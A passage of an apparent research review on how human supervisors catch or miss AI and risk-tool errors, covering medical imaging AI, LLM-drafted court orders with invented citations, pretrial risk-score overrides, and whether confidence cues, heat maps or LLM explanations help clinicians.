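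Error rates depend on the type of error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography studies published between 2019 and 2022, pooled results at different thresholds for calling a mammogram positive. As the threshold rose, false positives fell from about 72% to 11%, while false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. At any of these thresholds, a radiologist would encounter false alarms often and missed cancers very rarely.

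A newer evaluation with longer follow-up found more misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 NHS mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers that emerged in that time, against 43.7% for the first human reader. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, which implies it missed about eight per 1,000. Many of those would have been invisible on the original image. Even counting these, the system missed a cancer in under 1% of mammograms, far below the share of wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (30%) or the trial by Qazi and colleagues (three cases in six).

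Which cases contain the errors matters as much as how many errors there are. Real errors tend to fall on hard cases. In the lung trial, pathologists working alone were wrong in at least 68% of the readings that the model got wrong, compared with 17% overall. Researchers who plant errors can put them in any case. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the registration for the trial by Qazi and colleagues, says that the errors were to be subtle but identifiable by trained physicians. It is therefore fair to call a missed error a failure of checking, but the wrong advice can also turn more correct diagnoses into incorrect ones than a real model's errors could.

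The mix of patients in a test set can also distort how radiologists behave. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines how a high rate of cancer affects them, using a set in which half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, well under one in 100 do. A radiologist who sees cancer in half of her cases may well search an unmarked image harder than she would at work, where nearly every unmarked image is normal.

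A hospital could multiply the rate at which supervisors miss errors in laboratory studies by its own tool's error rate, but this would give only a first estimate of the harm. The hospital would have to follow up its own cases to improve that estimate.

### Checking a draft

A mark on a scan directs the supervisor to one spot, which she can inspect in seconds. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this is why AI helps more reliably with images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. The hypothesis fits drafted text well, because a draft contains many claims and nothing marks the doubtful ones.

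If a draft has 40 factual statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that it contains at least one error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would still let about 8% of such drafts through with a mistake. To do even that well, she would have to check all 40 statements, and usually 39 or 40 of them will be correct.

Different errors require different checks. A supervisor can catch an invented source just by trying to look it up, but she has to read a real source to find that it does not support the claim. An omission is harder to catch because nothing in the draft is false. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks her doctor whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. An LLM drafts a friendly reply with the usual dose and the advice to take it with food. Each statement might be true of most patients,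 but the reply leaves out that the combination can cause serious bleeding. However slowly the doctor reads the draft, she will notice the omission only if she remembers the warfarin or opens the medication list.

The physicians in the study of rare blood diseases had the same difficulty when the right diagnosis was missing from a list of ten. The list looked thorough, and they could find the gap only by thinking of the disease themselves. *Black Box Warning* gives the example of HIV treatment started too early in a patient with a cryptococcal infection. Advice to start treatment is normally good, so a doctor has to know the exception to see the mistake.

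Doctors in ordinary practice may rely on such text less than these examples suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, examined whether doctors who had a chatbot's help with referred patients copied its assessments. A statistical classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught, since a doctor could copy one wrong allergy or dose without changing the overall character of the note.

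### Court orders with invented citations

Two US federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, have given unusually clear accounts of how a false draft can get past everyone. Their letters, which Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, concern faulty rulings that their chambers issued that summer.

Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on an opinion in a securities case, without permission and against the policy of his chambers. The opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of some cases. The intern should have opened each case before relying on it. A colleague's citation check should have caught whatever the intern missed, but the opinion went onto the public docket before that check happened. A lawyer in the case pointed out the errors, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

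In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a challenge to a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named organisations that were not parties to the lawsuit and quoted words that were not in the state law. This draft, too, reached the docket before the usual review, and the state's lawyers noticed the problems within days. Wingate replaced the order and later required a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

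Printed copies of the cases make a false quotation easy to find, but they would not have revealed that the draft named the wrong parties. To catch that error, somebody had to compare the draft with the court's own file. The clerk was best placed to do this because he or she had just used the file to prepare the draft, but the judge also needed to know whose claims he was deciding.

By the judges' own accounts, the review that should have caught the errors in these two rulings never happened, so the rulings are not examples of a judge being lulled by fluent prose. The opposing lawyers did the checking instead, after the rulings were public. An appeal would have been far too slow to replace them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, decided *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* in October 2026, about 15 months after the faulty order.

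An invented citation does not prove that an AI system wrote it. In the South African case *FJL v TGO*, AI use was suspected, but the court made no finding. Whoever checks a draft must remove an authority that nobody can find, whatever its origin. The origin matters more when a court decides how to prevent further invented citations. A ban on LLMs in chambers would not have helped the California trial judge whose false citations came from the parties' own papers, but looking up every case before signing would have.

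## When supervisors override the system, and whether it helps

A judge can look up a citation she doubts in a draft ruling, but she can't look up whether a risk score is right, because the event it predicts hasn't happened yet. When she departs from the score, she is assuming that her own judgment of this defendant is more accurate than the score.

### What a useful override requires

Overrides make decisions more accurate only if the supervisor knows something relevant that the system doesn't, and weighs it well enough to more than offset the noise in her own judgment. Economists call anything the supervisor knows and the system doesn't "private information", but some of it predicts nothing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, give examples such as whether the local football team won that week.

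Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same score, the instrument recommends releasing all of them, and 200 would miss court. One judge overrides the recommendation for 200 people whose manner she dislikes. If manner has nothing to do with turning up, 160 of the 800 people she releases will miss court, or 20%, so her overrides have achieved nothing except to jail 200 people. A second judge asks how each defendant will get to court. She finds 200 with no transport, of whom 40% would miss it, against 15% of the others. If she detains those 200, only 120 of the 800 she releases will miss court, or 15%. (Bus fares might work as well as jail, but the score has nothing to offer on that either.)

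Both judges have an override rate of 20%, and the court's records look the same for each. A third judge might also detain 200 people because she thinks a missed hearing is very serious and wants to release only the safest defendants. She may agree with the score about each defendant's risk and still reject the recommendation. A fourth might be inconsistent and detain a man on Monday whom she would have released on Thursday. To tell these judges apart, a court would need to know how the released defendants behaved and how they would have behaved under a different decision.

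### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA, a risk assessment instrument that dozens of American jurisdictions use, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court, be arrested for a new crime or be arrested for a violent one. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

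The same judge decided every case and received the PSA in a random half of them. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Showing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

Seeing the PSA's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions measurably better. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who was arrested again. Neither kind of error changed significantly, nor did the two combined. The results were similar when they looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended bail and cases where it did not, so there was no sign that seeing the recommendation had made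 the judge better at knowing when to reject it.

### How a trial can measure errors that nobody sees

A randomised trial can measure the change in the first kind of error, even though the selective labels problem seems to make such errors impossible to count. These invented figures show how a trial can do this.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Released without bail, later rearrested** | 105 | 100 |
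| **Released without bail, not rearrested** | 595 | 580 |
| **Cash bail, behaviour without it unknown** | 300 | 320 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, so each contains about the same number, N, of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge imposed unnecessary bail on N − 595 people without the score and N − 580 with it. Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when we subtract, so showing the score led to 15 more unnecessary bail decisions. It also prevented five releases that would have ended in rearrest. In this example, showing the score added a net ten wrong decisions per 1,000 cases.

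The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a defendant learned that the instrument had rated him a low risk and behaved differently because of it, the comparison would fail. A defendant could plausibly learn of the rating in court. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing at which the official called the choice "a close call" and said in front of the defendant that he would go along with the PSA. Still, such remarks seem unlikely to have influenced many people's decisions about whether to commit a crime.

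### Why the score alone imposed more unnecessary bail

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. In some cases the PSA recommended bail but the judge released the defendant anyway. If that defendant then stayed out of trouble, the PSA would have imposed bail needlessly. In others the judge required bail although the PSA would have released the defendant. The researchers couldn't observe what these defendants would have done if released without bail, so they considered the best and worst possibilities.

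Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did, but it would not clearly have prevented more releases that ended in rearrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge did better than the PSA if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a rearrest. The data did not show which was better at lower ratios, and they did not favour the PSA at any ratio. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's headline finding that the PSA is less accurate than the judge. Someone who considers a new crime much worse than needless bail can't tell from this trial which was better.

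They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an LLM that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Newer models are far more capable, but a model given only age and criminal history still has no access to what the lawyers said at the hearing.

The best simple rule found was to show judges the PSA only when a defendant scored fairly high on the risk of both missing court and committing a new crime, and also had the flag for violence. This would have reduced the rate of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

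### The final results

All these figures come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with a two-year follow-up. However, that report compared what happened to defendants and did not count right and wrong decisions.

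The PSA again changed decisions modestly. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of that difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested for a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

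Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations but are not certain of either. One is that the PSA ranked risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail prevents little misconduct. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond but not if required to pay bail. If so, even a judge with perfect foresight could have prevented little crime through better bail decisions. She could still have spared people needless days in jail, but the PSA did not help with that either.

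### The same score in Utah

The PSA was harsher than the judge in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, using 9,855 first arrests. The judges held no hearing. They read the charges, an officer's short account of the arrest and whatever criminal history they looked up. In a random half of cases, they also saw the PSA.

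| Share of cases | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| **Both favour release without bail** | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| **PSA favours release, judge requires bail** | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| **PSA favours bail, judge releases** | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| **Both favour bail** | 29.0% | 30.3% |

If judges had not seen the PSA's recommendations, they would have decided differently from them in almost 58% of cases, nearly always more harshly. Seeing the recommendations lowered this to about 52%. When the PSA recommended release, judges who saw the recommendation still required bail 72% of the time.

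Whether the PSA improved these decisions depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the PSA, and the more harmful they assumed bail to be, the more often the decisions made with it were better. This makes sense because the PSA made judges more lenient. If bail is considered nearly harmless, the comparison doesn't show that the PSA helped.

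Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores in general because they estimate what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Of two men with the same score, one might stay out of trouble if he had bail money at stake, while the other would be rearrested either way. A judge who can tell them apart has good reason to treat them differently, even if the score is perfectly accurate. Nobody has shown that judges can do this, though, and Dane County's estimate of 5% suggests that few defendants are like the first man.

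### Which judges gain by overriding

The two PSA trials measured the average effect of showing judges a score. Angelova and colleagues asked which judges make better decisions than a score when they override it. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city with its own risk assessment instrument. The judges overrode 18% of the instrument's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

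To separate skill from goals, they compared each judge with the instrument at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the instrument had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people ranks defendants as the instrument does, so the defendants she releases will miss court or be rearrested at the same rate as those the instrument would have chosen. If the rates differ, she must be ranking people differently, either better or worse than the instrument does.

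The comparison requires knowing how some detained people would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. This let the researchers see how misconduct changed as judges released more of the people below a given score, and extend the trend to a judge who released all of them. If the trend doesn't continue, the results will be wrong, but several other ways of extending it gave similar answers.

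Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the usual rate. Roughly 90% of judges did worse than the instrument, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random.

The better judges were about as lenient as the rest, with similar politics and years of experience. They also overrode the instrument at similar rates, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used facts it left out, such as a defendant's address or signs of mental illness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that pretrial staff had noted. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, although that case had almost no bearing on the next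 defendant's risk. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best 10%, even with about 600 cases per judge, so a court would struggle to let only those judges override. It could more easily teach all judges to look at a defendant's finances before setting bail, or add useful facts to the instrument, though neither is certain to work.

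These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge imposed less unnecessary bail than following the score would have required. Part of the explanation is that comparing judge and instrument at the same release rate removes any difference in harshness. The Dane County comparison includes that difference, so the PSA may have done worse there because of where the local formula set the threshold for bail. The mid-Atlantic instrument also predicted misconduct well, while the PSA in Dane County apparently did not. Finally, the Dane County judge heard lawyers argue, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a report before a hearing of under five minutes, so they had less chance to learn anything the instrument had missed.

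Judges' mistakes can also be detected without comparing the judges with an instrument they use. Courthouse News reports that Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Because this is a share of judges and not a measure of how many cases an algorithm would get right, it doesn't support the article's claim that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. Rambachan says the effect of replacing judges would depend on the policymaker's goals.

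### A recommendation can change more than the prediction

Judges in Kentucky had seen risk scores for some time before they also received recommendations. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), the recommendations began in June 2011, but only in cases with scores below a cut-off. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score. In cases close to the cut-off, lenient recommendations made lenient bail 30–40% more common, although the judges had no new information about the defendants' risk.

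Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. If a man commits a crime after release, the judge can say that she followed the system's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on blame from others. In their theory, people treat the recommendation as a reference point, and a mistake made by departing from it feels worse than the same mistake made by following it. They therefore follow it even when their own information favors a different decision, and may decide better if the system sometimes withholds its recommendation. In both accounts, judges forgo useful overrides as well as bad ones.

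Public pressure can also affect whether judges follow the system. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. Judges knew no more about defendants just before an election than just after it, so private information can't explain the change.

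The effect of the tool as a whole also faded in Kentucky. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. A study of only the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

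The evidence on race is mixed. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for differing trends across the state. But Albright (2023) reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. The abstract of another version of the paper omits this result. Both findings can be true, since Stevenson looked at who was jailed and Albright at the bail judges set for people with the same score.

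### When the supervisor has another goal

Virginia gave judges scores for defendants' risk of reoffending, but judges must also consider other factors when sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but reoffending did not clearly fall. One reason was that judges were often lenient towards young defendants, who received high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence.

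Overrides that treat young defendants more leniently look like errors if they are measured by predicted crime. But better predictions won't change the mind of a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, so a court that wants to stop these overrides has to argue about punishment.

The same freedom can also serve indefensible motives. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, writes that Virginia judges used their discretion in ways that varied with race, even among defendants with identical scores. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could check, so a single file could not show whether a judge had been thinking of the defendant's age or his race. The pattern became visible only later, in a statistical study of many cases.

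Experiments with lay people suggest that seeing a risk score can change what people prioritize. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 people to make simulated government decisions about pretrial release and loans, with or without a risk assessment. They report that the assessment made people's predictions more accurate but also made them give more weight to risk. This shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the pretrial task and reduced government aid by 8.3% in the loan task. In an earlier study, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they found that people who saw an algorithm's prediction still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and responded to it in ways that raised predicted risk more for Black defendants. The participants were online workers with no defendant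 in front of them, so the results are weak evidence of how judges behave. They do show that a supervisor can get better at estimating risk without making better decisions.

### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that overrides can help comes from a fault in a child-welfare tool. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs and showed screeners wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared those scores with the ones the tool should have shown.

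The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Nobody had told them which scores were faulty, but they had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had information beyond the score. For example, a low score looks odd if the caller describes a child alone at night in a house with a long history of reports.

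The mid-Atlantic judges mostly worked from a page that listed the instrument's own inputs, plus a few other facts. This may explain why the screeners did better, but the judges also faced a harder test, because they had to improve on an instrument that was working as intended, while the screeners had to notice miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners were also good at spotting ordinary errors, where the score was calculated correctly but the child's situation was worse than it suggested.

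### How radiologists combine two opinions

Radiologists often know things from a patient's history, such as a week-long fever, that an AI tool can't detect from a chest X-ray alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history made their diagnoses more accurate, but on average the predictions did not. Angelova and colleagues, summarising the study, add the condition "unless contextual information is also included". The radiologists had a lot to gain from the predictions, because the AI system alone was more accurate than most of them.

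The radiologists gave the AI system's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 5% of patients like this one have pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray leads the radiologist to triple the odds of pneumonia, and the tool's result alone would multiply them by four. If the two were independent, she could multiply the odds by 12, which would raise the probability from 5% to 39%. But if the tool is responding to the same shadow, its result may already reflect nearly everything she saw, and the right answer is closer to 17%. She can still count the patient's fever as separate evidence, because the tool never had access to it.

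Telling radiologists to trust the tool more would correct one of these mistakes but could make the other worse. They need to know what the tool has already taken into account. A reader can give too little weight to a tool that is usually right and still be swayed enough to abandon a correct answer when the tool is wrong. The finding that the radiologists underweighted the tool is therefore compatible with the experiments in which wrong marks and suggestions easily misled readers.

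### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but not negligible 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). However, it did better than people alone.

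Adding the AI system tended to help where people were better than the system, but where the system was better, adding people tended to reduce accuracy. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, as judges do at bail hearings and doctors do in diagnosis. This is likely because people who know more than the system can also tell when to ignore it, while those who know less often override it wrongly.

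The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI systems are old. Better systems should make the second situation more common. The 2026 lung pathology trial by Guo, Zhang and colleagues closely fits that situation, because the pathologists did much better with the model's help but still worse than the model alone.

The Dane County results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern less well. The judge imposed less unnecessary bail than the PSA would have, so one might expect the two together to do better still, but showing the judge the PSA made no measurable difference. A system that performs worse than its supervisor can help only if it provides information the supervisor lacks, and the PSA summarised a criminal history that the judge could largely learn anyway. If the PSA also ranked defendants poorly, as Griffin and colleagues suspect, it had little to add.

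Which comparison matters depends on what the hospital or court is free to do. A court that must leave bail to a judge can't rely on the score alone, so it needs to know whether judges decide better with the score than without it. A hospital that may one day let software report some scans without a doctor reading them also needs to know whether doctors using the software do better than the software alone. In the pathologists' hospital, pathologists did 8.5 percentage points better with the model than without it, but their overrides left them six points below the model alone.

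## What a supervisor needs to know about the single case

The child-welfare screeners could resist faulty scores because they had heard the caller and could open the family's file. A supervisor without such outside knowledge needs some sign on the screen that a particular output is doubtful. Developers offer confidence scores, explanations, citations and records of the steps a system took. Any of these can make her more or less willing to accept an output, but they improve her decisions only if they help her tell wrong outputs from right ones.

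Suppose the head-scan tool gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, and a warning light comes on for 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. The tool is then wrong on 40% of the scans with a light and fewer than 5% of those without. The doctor should take a second look at the 150 scans with a light, but she shouldn't simply reverse the tool's answers, because 60% of them are right. Now suppose the light comes on for 30% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Answers with a light are then no more likely to be wrong than those without, but the light will probably still make her reject more answers. In the terms of signal detection theory, the first light can raise her sensitivity, while the second, like the hospital's general email warning, can only shift her criterion.

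### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the answers that a calibrated tool marks 80%, for example, 80% are correct. This matters because doctors act on the number. Suppose a tool reports 97% confidence that a patient has no bleed. A doctor who orders a second scan whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds 5% will send him home. If only 90% of the answers marked 97% are right, the real chance of a bleed is 10%, and she should have ordered the scan by her own rule.

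Calibration isn't enough, however. The table shows two tools that are each right on 900 of 1,000 scans.

| | Scans | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool A, 90% confident every time** | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| **Tool B, when 98% confident** | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| **Tool B, when 58% confident** | 200 | 116 | 84 |

Both tools are perfectly calibrated, but only tool B's score helps with a single case. Suppose the doctor has time to reread 200 scans. With tool A, she has to pick them at random and would find about 20 of the 100 errors. With tool B, she can reread the 200 low-confidence scans, which contain 84. Tool B's score would be useful even if its percentages were wrong, say 99% and 90%, because it would still put the doubtful scans in a separate group. The hospital could follow up enough scans to work out what each percentage should be, but correcting tool A's percentage would not help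 the doctor choose which scans to reread.

An LLM's stated confidence needs particular scrutiny because the model generates it as text, just as it generates the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues had five LLMs check restaurant recommendations and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, a gap too small to help anyone pick out its mistakes. Google's gemma-3-27b did much better, averaging 75.6 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. A hospital therefore can't know whether an LLM's confidence is informative until it tests that particular model on cases with known answers, and it has to test again after an update.

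### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

A supervisor can ask several models instead of asking one model how sure it is of its own answer. Qazi and colleagues did this in their second randomised trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained in using LLMs diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

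The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw two cues: first ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, then a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. The light was based on three LLMs' average confidence that the recommendation was right. Qazi and colleagues named the three in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was the model that had made the recommendations.

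The light was red if the three models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95, 95 and 75 would average 88 and turn the light red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 95 would turn it orange.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored the answers in much the same way as in the researchers' first trial.

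The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so on its own it could not show which three recommendations were wrong. It could have made physicians warier of all six, or led them to read everything more carefully, which might also have helped them notice errors. The traffic light could vary from case to case, so it is the more likely source of any improvement in telling good advice from bad.

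The 7.6-point gain is also an average over six cases. Physicians could have improved by catching planted errors, by making better use of the correct recommendations, or both. If they had just become more suspicious, they should have done better on the flawed cases and somewhat worse on the others, but an overall average would not show this.

The use of planted errors may also make the light look more effective than it is. The researchers put the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was not judging its own mistakes. In a clinic, it would have to rate its own wrong answers as doubtful. If the other two models had learned the same misconception, all three could give a wrong diagnosis a high confidence rating, and the physician would see a green light. The light would probably catch fewer of ChatGPT's natural errors than of these planted ones, but this trial does not show how many fewer.

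The 7.6 points measure something different from the 14.0 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' performance in the group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. That trial used an older model and compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so the two numbers don't show that the cues undo about half of the damage.

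### Heat maps on chest X-rays

A traffic-light signal can warn a doctor that an AI's answer is doubtful, but it doesn't show her what is wrong with it. Explanations are meant to do that. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning and notice when it is bad.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians do notice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They assessed two patients without AI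 and six with an AI model's predictions. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

For three of the six patients, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Because pneumonia is a lung infection, a clinician who understood the map had good grounds to reject the prediction.

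| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | +2.9 points |
| **Ordinary model with heat maps** | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points |
| **Biased model with heat maps** | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes a modest benefit, but even at its upper end clinicians would do worse than without AI. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Somebody who doesn't know that the colours mark the areas that influenced the prediction may mistake a patch over the spine for a finding.

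Heat maps help even less when a model makes an ordinary mistake. A patch over the lower left lung confirms that the model responded to the lung, but the patient could have pneumonia there or fluid from heart failure. The doctor has to read that part of the X-ray herself to decide which, as she would have without the map.

Later evidence has not been much more favorable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

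### Three formats for an LLM's diagnosis

An LLM can give its reasons in words, which should be easier to check than a patch of colour. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of presenting an LLM's advice. They gave 101 US radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, 20 short cases each with CT or MRI images. Some worked alone. The others had advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

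Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Showing them a single diagnosis added 5.0 points and showing them a ranked list added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

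Their own figures on who followed what only partly support that conclusion. The ranges in the table cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Single diagnosis** | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| **Ranked list of five** | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were far less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than those who saw the list. But those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation resisted wrong diagnoses just as well. Compared with the single diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept right answers.

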